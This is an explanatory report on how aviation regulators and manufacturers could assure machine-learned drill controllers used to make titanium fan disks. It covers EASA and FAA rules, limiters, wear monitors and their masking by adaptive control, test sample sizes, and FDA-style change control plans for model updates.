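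EASA sorts applications by how much authority the software has. At Level 1, the software helps a person, who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, the software can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the software has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

Inspection software that marks suspicious areas for an inspector fits Level 1, and software that accepts parts with nobody checking fits Level 3. An adaptive drill is harder to classify. The operator can stop it, which suggests Level 2, but if it changes its feed several times during a two-minute hole while the operator is running other machines, nobody is really overseeing the changes. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. In that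 case, the drill would probably fit better in Level 3, which the 2024 paper does not cover.

That paper also left most of the guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for later. This method would be a natural way to train a controller to drill quickly without overloading the drill. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

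EASA also limits how critical the software can be. Aircraft engineers grade software by the consequences its failure could have, as A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major) or D (minor). In the 2024 paper, EASA would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

A drill controller has no such grade, because the scale applies to functions of the aircraft. Grading the controller by its worst consequence, a burst fan disk, would put it at A or B, and EASA would not accept it. That would be too harsh, because a damaged hole also has to get past the power monitor and later inspections before it can cause an accident, and a factory can cut up test parts before it sells any. Still, it is odd that EASA would refuse a learned system on board whose failure could burst a disk, while its AI guidance sets no clear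 limit on one that drills the disk.

### Learning assurance

The main new idea in the concept paper is learning assurance. Ordinary airborne software goes through development assurance, in which engineers write requirements, derive more detailed ones and check the code against each. Training a model does not produce code that engineers can check this way. EASA therefore asks developers to show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements, perform well on data not used in training and remain reliable under adverse conditions.

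EASA wrote the objectives with systems such as landing aids in mind, but the company can apply them to the learned drill controller. It would first define the conditions in which the controller will work, such as one titanium alloy, drills that have cut up to 24 holes, and a range of spindle power and coolant pressure. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain. The company would then set requirements for the data and check that the data cover those conditions. A training set with no holes from worn drills would fail this check, however large it was.

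The company would next split the data into training, tuning and test sets, as ENIQ also advises for inspection software. It would record the model's design and training settings, measure its performance on the test set, and check how it behaves under poor conditions, such as a noisy power signal. After installing the model on the machine's own computer, the company would repeat the tests, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its output.

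EASA also asks for quantified "generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its development data. This kind of statistical evidence would be expensive to gather in a factory. By the same arithmetic as in the 29-flaw trial, a company that wanted 95 per cent confidence that its controller damages fewer than 1 hole in 1,000 would need about 3,000 sound test holes in a row, or 125 disks with 24 holes each. Metallurgists would have to section every hole. Using small specimens would reduce the cost, but it would still be high, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

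Learning assurance is hard to apply to machining, partly because it was designed for models whose answers developers can check in large numbers, such as a system that finds a runway in a picture. A drill controller has few labeled examples to check against, especially of rare events such as packed chips.

Other objectives transfer easily. The system should detect inputs outside the range the company tested and record enough data for an investigator to explain its behaviour later. The company should number each version, control changes to it and archive the data behind it. Manufacturers already do most of this for numerical-control programs, though they may not archive training data.

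### When a factory tool needs qualification

The statement most relevant to production is in EASA's September paper and concerns AI tools used by approved organisations, which in European law include production organisations. EASA proposes that each field of aviation have a filter to decide which tools need qualification, meaning evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its job. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without such a check, an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

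This test gives fairly clear results in the factory. Suppose a learned system adjusts a cutting tool's position to hold a diameter, and a gauge then measures it on every part. The system might not need qualification, because the gauge verifies the result, provided the adjustment affects nothing else. A system that varies the feed rate while machining a fan disk's holes would need qualification, since nobody can check the surface condition of a disk that the company intends to sell. So would inspection software that accepts parts on its own.

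Software that marks images for an inspector is a borderline case. If the inspector still examines the whole image, EASA's test seems to exempt the software. ENIQ, the nuclear inspection network, wants such software qualified even then. Its approach is safer, because an inspector who has seen the marks can no longer judge the image fully independently of them.

EASA offered this test as a contribution to an international discussion, and it is not law. In the same paper, EASA lists current uses of AI, including help for pilots and air traffic controllers, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis, but not manufacturing. EASA would still need to write the filter for production.

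### The European proposals

EASA began to turn its concept paper into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice's general specifications for trustworthy AI cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice applies to Levels 1 and 2 and to both supervised and unsupervised learning (training on labelled and unlabelled data), and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that EASA limits how critical the AI can be and rules out systems that continue to learn in safety-related use. If EASA applied those terms to production, they would rule out a process controller that keeps learning in use, but one that stops learning before use could still be approved at lower levels of criticality.

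The consultation closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses to the comments by September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation, but it had not appeared by September either.

The second proposal is the one that matters for factories, because the general specifications presumably bind a production organisation only once the production rules refer to them. The proposal could well add that reference. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists holders of production approvals among the affected parties and puts Regulation 748/2012, which contains Part 21, first among the regulations to amend. Neither point is conclusive. The list of affected parties covers nearly everyone EASA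 regulates, including aerodromes and training schools, and Part 21 also governs design, so EASA could amend it without changing anything for factories.

### The AI Act and "safety components"

EASA is writing these rules partly because of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 brings them into aviation indirectly, by amending the EU's civil aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems that are "safety components". On its consultation page, EASA cites both provisions as the basis of its 2025 proposal.

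The EU revised the arrangement in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the text agreed in June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes for aviation were small. They extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation and left EASA and the national authorities in charge of approvals, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the amendments minor and says they are meant to ensure that the high-risk requirements are applied consistently.

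The phrase "safety components" limits Article 108's effect on manufacturing. Flight-control software is a component of an aircraft, but the software in a drilling machine is a component of a machine that stays in the factory. On a natural reading, the article therefore does not oblige the Commission to write rules for drilling software, however much the safety of the drilled disk depends on it. EASA can still go further than the article requires.

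The drilling machine comes under the EU's machinery regulation, which the Omnibus also changed. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery that apply by 2 August 2028. These will be health and safety requirements for the machine, for example that a learned system reliably stops the spindle when someone opens the guard. So a controller could meet all of them and still overheat the wall of a hole.

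### The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE

Industry standards often supply the detail that regulations leave out. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee is writing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The FAA supports the work, and EASA follows it.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft of their joint committee's standard. The first issue will apply to airborne and air traffic systems and to models that developers train on labelled data and then hold fixed. It stops at level C and leaves out information security and human factors. The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee,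 still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

A factory could not apply the standard as written, because the standard's process begins by assessing the hazards of a function on an aircraft or in air traffic control. But one of its concepts would transfer well. The committee treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, a "machine learning constituent". On the drill, this unit would include the filter that smooths the spindle-power signal before it reaches the model. A technician who changed the filter would then be changing the controller, even if the model stayed the same.

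### Do the existing production rules suffice?

The argument for applying existing rules to AI in production is that they are general. Section 21.137 applies to a manufacturing process regardless of what controls the machine. The FAA acknowledges that its regulations and guidance were not written with AI in mind but considers them general enough to apply to it. Under the existing rules, a company would have to validate a learned controller, hold it fixed and evaluate every change, much as it would for a new type of drill. A controller that keeps learning during use would not meet those conditions, which is consistent with the FAA's cautious view of such systems.

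Production also has an advantage over avionics because it has never depended on tracing software's internal parameters to requirements. The FAA's main difficulty with learned software on aircraft is that engineers cannot do this tracing. A manufacturer can cut open and inspect holes drilled by a learned controller as it would any others, even if nobody can fully explain how the controller works.

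Cutting up sample holes to check the process works only if the next hole resembles the samples, and an adaptive controller varies the cut on purpose. The existing rules state the goal but don't specify how many holes the company should section, which combinations of sensor readings to cover, or what the machine should do with a combination that never occurred in training. The Aerospace Industries Association's machining guidelines come closest to answering these questions, but they are not FAA policy.

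In the roadmap, the FAA expected its performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned software on aircraft, but it judged the existing software guidance inadequate and supported work on new standards. In production, too, the regulations are probably adequate and the guidance inadequate, but the FAA has not announced equivalent work for factories.

Another weakness is that regulators depend on the company to tell them about changes. A company could regard a controller as a detail of its tooling, much as Pratt & Whitney did with the coolant channel drill. The European requirement for prior approval of significant changes protects somewhat better, but the company still judges first which changes are significant.

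The existing rules therefore already let a regulator reject a learned controller or demand more evidence for it. But they lack an agreed standard of evidence, so two inspectors could reasonably ask for different things from two factories with the same machine. Regulators could fix this without a new regulation. The FAA could add the evidence it expects for adaptive machining to its advisory circulars on life-limited engine parts, and EASA could add its test for qualifying tools to the Part 21 guidance when it publishes the second proposal.

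## Keeping a learned controller within validated limits

Without an agreed standard of evidence, a company that wants a learned controller to machine disks has to write its own argument that the disks will be safe. The argument below is an example with invented figures, and no manufacturer has submitted it. It concerns a drill that cuts 24 bolt holes in a titanium fan disk. A learned model, held fixed after training, sets the feed and the spindle speed. The company has validated feeds from 0.08 to 0.13 millimetres per turn and speeds from 300 to 500 turns per minute. Every ten seconds the model reads the spindle power, the vibration and the number of holes the drill has cut, then requests new settings, which makes about twelve requests during a two-minute hole.

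The company claims that it will not release a disk whose metal the controller has damaged enough to shorten its published life. It offers three premises:

1. Every command that reaches the machine lies inside the validated window.
2. An independent monitor catches abnormal cuts.
3. Testing shows that bad disks are rare.

The Aerospace Industries Association advises fixed settings for drilling but accepts automatic adjustment within validated limits for turning. The reasoning behind its drilling advice also applies to turning.

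### A limiter for the commands

The company can make the premise about commands true without knowing anything about the model. It puts a small separate program, a limiter, between the model and the machine. The limiter first clips each request to the window:

clipped feed = the requested feed, but never below 0.08 or above 0.13.

The limiter then changes the feed by at most 0.01 in each ten-second interval. If the feed is 0.10 and the model requests 0.15, the limiter clips the request to 0.13 and sends 0.11. Reaching 0.13 takes two more intervals. The speed has similar limits. If the model sends nothing or a non-numeric value, the limiter moves in the same small steps to a fixed feed of 0.10 millimetres and a fixed speed of 400 turns.

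The limiter is only a few lines long, so engineers can check it completely. Its guarantee holds whatever the model outputs. The company should run the limiter separately from the model, prevent the model from altering it, and log both the requested and the sent values.

Clipping the feed and the speed separately is not always enough. Tests might show that 500 turns with a feed of 0.08 overheats the wall, although each value is acceptable on its own. The limiter therefore has to check the two values together, including the combinations the machine passes through when it changes settings.

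The actual feed and speed can differ from what the model commands, because the drive may lag or an operator may turn the override dial. The Aerospace Industries Association wants the machine to lock out feed and speed overrides while it drills a hole. The company should also measure the actual feed and speed with sensors that the model does not control.

### What a window at fixed settings leaves out

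The company validated its window by drilling each test hole at one feed and one speed, but the controller changes both during a hole. If the controller could choose only six feeds, from 0.08 to 0.13 in steps of 0.01, twelve unrestricted choices would give 6 to the power 12, or about 2.2 billion, possible sequences. Limiting each change to one step reduces this to about 458,000, which is still far too many to test, and that count excludes changes in speed.

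Most of these sequences are probably harmless. Heat is the easiest concern to address, because a hole drilled entirely at the hottest permitted setting should get hotter than one drilled at that setting only part of the time. Chips and vibration are less predictable. Changing the feed changes the thickness of the chips, and chips of mixed shapes may clear the hole less well. A feed that rises and falls regularly might also make a long drill vibrate, even when neither the higher nor the lower feed would do so alone.

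The company can therefore drill specimens using a few severe sequences, such as the fastest permitted rise in feed near the bottom of the hole and a change of direction at every request, and then section the walls. It can also cap the total adjustment in a hole. If the rises and falls in the feed may add up to no more than 0.04 millimetres, the number of sequences drops to about 25,500. Once the controller reaches this cap, the limiter holds the feed constant until the hole is finished.

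The controller's most-used settings may also lie at the edge of the window. *Adaptive control systems for machining* points out that systems designed to cut as fast as a constraint allows always operate on that constraint. A model trained to save time would probably spend much of each hole near 500 turns and 0.13 millimetres. The company should test that corner more heavily than the others, because normal production would run there.

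Tool wear is another gap. The company may have tested the window with drills worn by 24 holes at 400 turns. Taylor's formula, the standard rule for tool life, is

cutting speed × (tool life)^n = a constant,

where n is often about 0.25 for carbide tools. Raising the speed from 400 to 500 turns then cuts the life in minutes by about 59 per cent. Each hole takes less time at the higher speed, but it still uses up nearly twice as much of the drill's life. A drill that has cut 24 holes at 500 turns would be about as worn as one that has cut 47 holes at 400, and the company has no test results for such a drill.

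Loss of coolant is the most serious gap. The window assumes that coolant reaches the cut, and no feed or speed inside the window makes up for its loss. A limiter would have allowed every machine command used to drill the damaged hole that led to the Pensacola accident. The argument therefore depends heavily on the monitor.

### How constant power hides a worn drill

A worn drill needs more energy to remove the same amount of metal, so the spindle draws more power. The monitor relies on this, but a controller can cancel the effect:

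cutting power = cutting energy per unit volume × volume removed per second.

For a hole of fixed diameter, the volume removed per second is proportional to feed times speed. A controller that reduces the feed as the cutting energy per unit volume rises can hold the power constant while the drill deteriorates.

Commercial controllers, such as one from Caron Engineering, work this way. *Real-Time AI-Driven Milling Digital Twin Towards Extreme Low-Latency* (2025) describes a system that predicts wear and responds similarly. When a tool has used 80 per cent of its predicted life, the system can either replace it or reduce the feed or speed to slow further wear.

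Younas, Jaffery and colleagues (2019), in *Tool Wear Progression and its Effect on Energy Consumption*, measured the effect while turning bars of the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V without coolant. In their fastest cut, at 200 metres per minute, the energy rose by about 70 per cent, from 1.36 joules per cubic millimetre when the worn band on the tool's edge had reached 0.3 millimetres to 2.31 at maximum wear. At 45 to 50 metres per minute, the tools wore less and the energy changed little. The drill in the example cuts more slowly still, so the 70 per cent increase indicates what severe wear can do and is not a forecast for this drill.

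The monitor's yellow limit stays at 800 millivolts and its red limit at 1,000. The baseline signal is 700 millivolts, measured at 0.10 millimetres and 400 turns. The table shows the signal as the cutting energy rises above its baseline level. In the last two columns, the controller's target is a signal of 700 millivolts, and the limiter stops the controller at 0.08 millimetres and 300 turns.

| Rise in cutting energy | Fixed settings | Controller lowers feed | Controller lowers feed and speed |
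|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 875, yellow | 700, no alarm | 700, no alarm |
| 40% | 980, yellow | 784, no alarm | 700, no alarm |
| 70% | 1,190, red | 952, yellow | 714, no alarm |
| 100% | 1,400, red | 1,120, red | 840, yellow |

A 70 per cent rise makes the machine withdraw the drill immediately if the settings are fixed, but it sets off no alarm if a controller can lower both settings. The calculation slightly overstates this effect, because thinner chips usually take more energy per unit volume. The controller breaks no rule in any of these cases, because every command stays inside the window.

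Lowering the feed may reduce the heat from a worn drill, so the controller is not necessarily making the cut worse, but the alarm limits no longer indicate the drill's condition. Hassan, Sadek and Attia (2022) make a related criticism in *Intelligent Cyber-Physical Monitoring and Control of I4.0 Machining Systems*, that controllers which hold force or power constant do not account for how the changed feed affects the part at different levels of wear.

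### Restoring the alarm

The simplest remedy is to correct the signal for the actual settings:

corrected signal = measured signal × (0.10 ÷ actual feed) × (400 ÷ actual speed).

Where a 70 per cent rise gave 714 millivolts, the correction gives 714 × 1.25 × 1.33, or about 1,190 millivolts, and the red alarm sounds. The company has to check with test drillings that power varies in proportion to feed and speed, and adjust the formula if it does not.

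The monitor also needs its own sensor. If it shares a power sensor with the controller and that sensor reads 25 per cent low, a true signal of 1,300 millivolts appears as 975, which is below the red limit. The controller may even raise the feed because the load appears light. Coolant flow and pressure are useful additional signals because changing the feed does not hide a coolant supply failure.

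Vibration can also reveal wear. Hassan and his colleagues developed software that separates the effects of wear and cutting settings on a vibration signal. In more than 500 milling tests on titanium and aluminium, it correctly identified the tool's condition 98 per cent of the time. After training on one combination of settings for each tool condition, it worked on up to 79 others, which makes it promising for a machine that keeps changing its settings. But if it made errors at the same rate in drilling, it would give about one wrong answer for every two disks. It is also a learned model, so the company would have to qualify it separately.

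A tool-life count protects against gradual wear without interpreting a signal. The machine counts the holes each drill has cut, giving more weight to those cut at higher speeds, and does not start another hole once the total reaches the limit. The model can use the count but cannot reset it. The count does not protect against sudden damage, such as a drill chipping early in its life.

The controller's own adjustments are also evidence of wear, and Caron Engineering suggests using the drop in feed to trigger a wear limit. In the example, the machine could call for a new drill whenever the controller has lowered the feed by more than 10 per cent from its value with a fresh drill. The company could also restrict the controller to a fixed speed and feeds from 0.09 to 0.11. The 70 per cent rise would then produce a signal of 1,071 millivolts and set off the red alarm even without the correction,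 but the controller would save less time.

### How many disks would prove the claim?

The remaining premise is that testing shows bad disks to be rare. Suppose the controller spoils a proportion p of disks, and that one bad disk makes another no more likely. As in the 29-flaw trial for inspections, the chance that n disks in a row are all good is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this chance to 5 per cent, for 95 per cent confidence, gives

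n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p when p is small.

To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs to test 2,995 disks and find no bad ones. To support 1 in a million, it needs to test about 3 million, again with no bad ones. If the test finds one bad disk, the company needs about 4,700 disks to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Since only sectioning reliably reveals overheated metal, the company would have to destroy every disk it tested. A sample of 2,995 is about as large as the whole group of 3,041 hubs that the FAA was planning to have inspected after the Pensacola accident. The FAA's limit for damage in blade slots is a 2 in 100,000 chance that the disk breaks during its life, and showing this by testing alone would take about 150,000 disks. If 1 hub in 3,041 is bad, cutting up only 100 of them would miss the problem 97 per cent of the time.

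Inspecting the disks without destroying them allows a larger sample but makes each result weaker evidence. If the inspection finds only half of the damaged disks, the company needs twice as many clean results. Drilling small specimens is cheaper, but holes cut by the same drill on the same day are not independent evidence. A clean record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

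Tests are more useful when they measure how well the protections work. Suppose production logs show that something abnormal, such as packed chips or a failed coolant pump, happens in 1 hole in 1,000. The company can count these events without cutting up a disk. The company then deliberately causes similar events in specimens with the learned controller running, and the monitor catches all 299. This supports a miss rate below 1 in 100, with 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 1 undetected event in 100,000 holes, or about 1 in 4,200 disks. To show the same thing by cutting up finished disks, the company would need about 12,500 disks.

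This calculation covers only the events that engineers have thought to provoke, and real events may be harder to detect than staged ones. It also counts only damage that follows an abnormal event, so the company still needs the window tests for normal cutting. Destructive tests can calibrate the monitor and support the window, but they cannot by themselves establish that the disks are safe.

### Run-time assurance

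The limiter and the monitor follow an idea that aircraft engineers call run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted system watches a complex one and overrides it when necessary. Members of the group that revised F3269, the main standard on the subject, trace the idea to the simplex architecture, a 1998 proposal for control systems. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a safety monitor that checks the complex function or the behaviour of the whole system. When the monitor detects a problem, a switch hands control to a recovery function, which keeps the system in a safe state.

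ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents the use of a trusted monitor and recovery function as an alternative to proving a complex function correct during design. One worked example is a machine-learning autopilot. The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. If a failure of the complex function could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the recovery function need the highest level.

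The most useful rule for a factory concerns coverage. For every operating point, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add one or forbid operation at that point. Applied to the drill, the rule gives a list like this:

| Condition | What detects it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Request outside the window | Limiter | Nearest permitted setting |
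| Sensor readings unlike the training data | Input check | Fixed settings |
| Worn drill | Corrected power signal, tool-life count | Change the drill |
| Failed coolant supply | Flow and pressure sensors | Withdraw the drill, hold the disk |
| Chips that block coolant from one patch of wall | Perhaps the power signal | Withdraw the drill, hold the disk |

The last row describes what probably happened at Pensacola. Flow and pressure sensors could miss it, and the power might not rise enough to set off the alarm. Under the rule, the company would have to find a better signal or stop drilling in this way, perhaps by returning to pecking to clear the chips. The same gap exists at fixed settings, so some conventional drilling would also fail the rule.

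ASTM developed the standard with unmanned aircraft in mind and says that it may also apply to crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. Its idea of recovery does not suit machining well, because an aircraft that flies too low can climb again, but overheated titanium stays damaged. The monitor therefore has to act before the damage occurs. If it acts too late to save the part, the factory can still protect passengers by stopping the machine and keeping the disk out of service.

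Nagarajan and colleagues warn against switching frequently between the complex function and the recovery function. Frequent switching would also cause trouble on a drill, because each switch would add another jump in feed or speed. A sensible rule is that once the machine has gone back to fixed settings, it keeps them until the disk is finished.

An aircraft's sensors measure its height and speed directly, but no sensor measures the surface condition at the bottom of a hole. A run-time monitor can instead detect causes of damage, such as lost coolant, a worn drill or a wrong speed, and engineers can test a monitor much more easily than a neural network. For causes that leave no signal, however, critics could fairly object that run-time assurance only moves the problem from the model to the monitor.

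### Overarching Properties

Another method organises the whole argument instead of adding a device. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a neural network in a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. DAL A is the strictest assurance level for aircraft functions. A team from GE Aerospace and its partners produced this July 2026 report for the FAA. It is not FAA policy, but the FAA and NASA are considering the method as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit.

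Under this method, a developer must show that a product has three properties. Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the product. Correctness means that the product meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

These properties help to locate the masking problem in the drill controller. Suppose the requirement is to hold spindle power at a target. A controller that hides a worn drill meets this requirement, so Correctness holds, but Intent fails because the requirement omitted that the monitor needs a usable signal. Suppose instead that the requirement is to finish the hole quickly within the window, and the model has learned by itself to slow down when the drill wears. Masking the alarm is then a side effect, so Innocuity fails.

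Engineers cannot trace each part of a neural network to a requirement, so Paul and colleagues handle such side effects by treating any behaviour that could contribute to a failure of the larger system as a failure condition of the component. This applies even when the network is working as its developers expected. Each condition then needs a requirement, either on the component or on something downstream of it. For the drill, a downstream requirement could be that the monitor corrects its signal for the actual feed and speed.

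Their design has three identical units, each with a camera, a filter that rejects unfamiliar images, and a neural network. If all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row, the aircraft's flight management system announces a failure. This method does not carry over well to drilling, because three models that take readings from one drill share its sensors and probably their training data, so they can agree and all be wrong. The same could happen on the runway at night. The network was trained on 179,327 simulated images from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days, yet its average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions.

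The input filter is easier to use in a factory than on an aircraft. If it rejects an image during a landing, the aircraft loses information it needs. A drill can go back to fixed settings when the filter rejects an unusual combination of power and vibration, and drilling then takes a few seconds longer.

The hardest objection is that Innocuity depends on engineers identifying every failure condition. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove for real-world systems. They also leave open how to define an unfamiliar input and how to assign probabilities to a network's failures. A company using the method for the drill would therefore still need the test evidence described above. However, ordinary failure analysis of a drilling process also depends on people thinking of the right failures. Writing down each condition and its remedy lets a reviewer look for what is missing, and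 the limiter restricts the effects of an overlooked failure.

### Safety built into the learning

Recent research, much of it on reinforcement learning, tries to make the learned controller itself safer. The closest match to disk drilling comes from surgery. *Multimodal Adaptive Control for Safe Robotic Craniotomy Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a model that sets the feed, spindle speed and cutting depth while a robot cuts through a skull. Sensors cannot measure the cutting temperature, so the system estimates its rise from force and sound. The model was trained on recorded data rather than by experimenting, an approach that would also suit a factory.

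That controller learns its safety limits through penalties. When the force or the estimated temperature passes a threshold, its reward falls in proportion to the square of the excess. The controller can still learn to exceed a threshold if the gain outweighs the penalty. For example, if faster cutting added 5 points and a temperature 2 degrees over the threshold subtracted 4, exceeding the threshold would give the higher score. A separate limiter could block a feed or speed outside the window, but it could not enforce a limit on a temperature that nobody measures.

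A polishing experiment shows more clearly how hard limits can hinder learning. *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025) compares ways of teaching a robot to polish. One method restricted the robot's velocity, force and position throughout training, and after 300,000 steps the robot covered less than half of the task. A hybrid method that gradually handed control to the learned model was more successful, and it tracked force and velocity better than a tuned conventional controller. For a disk, the company could do this training on scrap metal and then freeze the model. Force and velocity are measurable, so the experiment gives no evidence about damage that sensors cannot detect.

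Other methods estimate how far a prediction might be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a backup for unsafe actions with statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which builds an error margin from past errors. Suppose a company compares 99 predictions of spindle power with the measured values and takes the 95th smallest error as its margin. If the next hole resembles the earlier ones, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the next error will fall within the margin. The adaptive version widens the margin after misses, so it remains useful when conditions change.

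These are general methods for controllers, and machining does not always provide the feedback that adaptive margins need. The system can widen the margin after a miss only if it detects the miss. It can detect misses in spindle power, which it measures a moment later, but not in the depth of damaged metal in a disk that the company sells. A 95 per cent margin is also much too weak for this purpose on its own, because it allows a miss in 1 prediction out of 20.

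Supporters can answer that the safety argument does not have to depend on these margins, because the limiter and the monitor still apply. A controller that slows down when its predictions become uncertain should set off fewer alarms and scrap fewer disks. That is a good reason to use the methods for productivity, provided the company tests whether the slowing hides tool wear.

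## Approving updates to a learned controller

A company that holds a learned controller fixed will still want to replace it occasionally. Suppose version 3 of a drill controller has been used on fan disks for six months. It slows the drill too late as the drill wears, so the yellow alarm interrupts about 1 hole in 100. The engineers retrain the model on the new data, and version 4 slows down earlier. To make up the time, it also drills the early holes faster, a change the engineers did not request. The drawing, drill, machine, numerical-control program and limits of the validated window stay the same.

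The Aerospace Industries Association's list of changes that could be substantial does not mention retrained models, but it is open-ended and includes process parameters, which the model sets. Suppose version 3 drilled 10 per cent of its holes near the fastest corner of the window and version 4 drills 60 per cent there. Then 1,000 disks will contain 14,400 such holes instead of 2,400. If 1 in 5,000 of them has damage, a rate far too low for the window tests to have revealed, the company should expect about three damaged holes instead of less than one. Retraining is therefore a process change, and the approver has to decide how much evidence it needs.

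### Three ways to treat a new version

The strictest policy is to treat every new version of the controller as a substantial change and revalidate the process. The partners in the ACCENT project put the cost of one tooling change at about EUR 135,000. If retraining cost as much, four updates a year would come to EUR 540,000. To avoid that expense, companies would leave a version with a known fault in production. The FAA describes the same tension for aircraft software in its AI roadmap. Having to assure every version limits how often a developer can update, so the agency wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the size of the revision.

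The most permissive policy accepts any version whose commands stay inside the validated window. The machining guidelines seem to support this, since they allow changes inside the window without new validation. The policy costs almost nothing once the company has installed a limiter. But a limiter controls only which settings the drill uses, not how often it uses them, and a new version could start to prevent the power monitor from detecting worn drills while staying within every limit.

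The company could instead approve a class of updates in advance. It writes a plan listing the kinds of retraining it expects, the tests each new version must pass and what counts as passing, and its specialists approve the plan once. This takes more work at the start and some work at every release. The main weakness is that someone has to choose the right tests before seeing the model. Pratt & Whitney's rule for "insignificant" drilling changes was also an approval in advance, and the drill that damaged the Pensacola hub was introduced under it. A plan improves on that rule only if it requires a cutting test on real metal before each new version is released.

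For small updates, approval in advance seems the best of the three. A change outside the plan, such as a new sensor input, would go back to full validation.

### What a medical plan contains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already approves AI updates this way. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the specified changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

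The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a change control plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release it. The impact assessment describes the risks and benefits of each change, alone and combined with the others.

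The manufacturer has to compare a new version with both the last one and the original. If it compared only with the last one and allowed a 2 per cent loss each time, the tenth update could be 18 per cent worse than the original. Test data must be independent of training data and should generally come from different sites. If a version fails its tests because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the version.

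In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company plans to retrain a patient monitor's model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can predict a patient's instability before it begins. This may be an improvement, but the plan did not include it, so the company would need a new application to advertise the ability. Version 4's faster drilling of early holes is a similar unplanned change. A drilling plan should therefore specify how far the distribution of feeds and speeds may shift, as well as how many alarms the company hopes to avoid.

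The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current, final guidance. It only makes recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* would extend these plans beyond AI, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it for finalisation that year. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for other countries that want similar plans.

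Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study it covers could not identify what was holding companies back. There is therefore little evidence of how such plans work in practice.

### How far the comparison holds for metal

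The medical example closest to drilling is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, then checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events. If the manufacturer has to replace the planned reference standard, the FDA's term for the method of establishing the correct answer, the update falls outside the plan. The reference standard for a drilled hole is cutting it open, so an update would also fall outside the plan if the company ran short of specimens and switched to eddy current testing.

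The differences between the ventilator software and the drill controller matter more than the similarities. A clinician enters the ventilator settings, whereas the drill controller acts directly. Patients respond within hours or days, and the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each update. The Pensacola hub, by contrast, burst seven and a half years after Volvo drilled it. A company updating its controller every three months would release 30 versions in that time. Monitoring disks in service would reveal a bad version much too late, so nearly all the evidence for an update has to come before its release.

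A medical developer can also run a new model on stored X-rays and compare its answers with the known diagnoses. Stored drilling data are less useful, because the new controller would have chosen different settings and produced a different cut.

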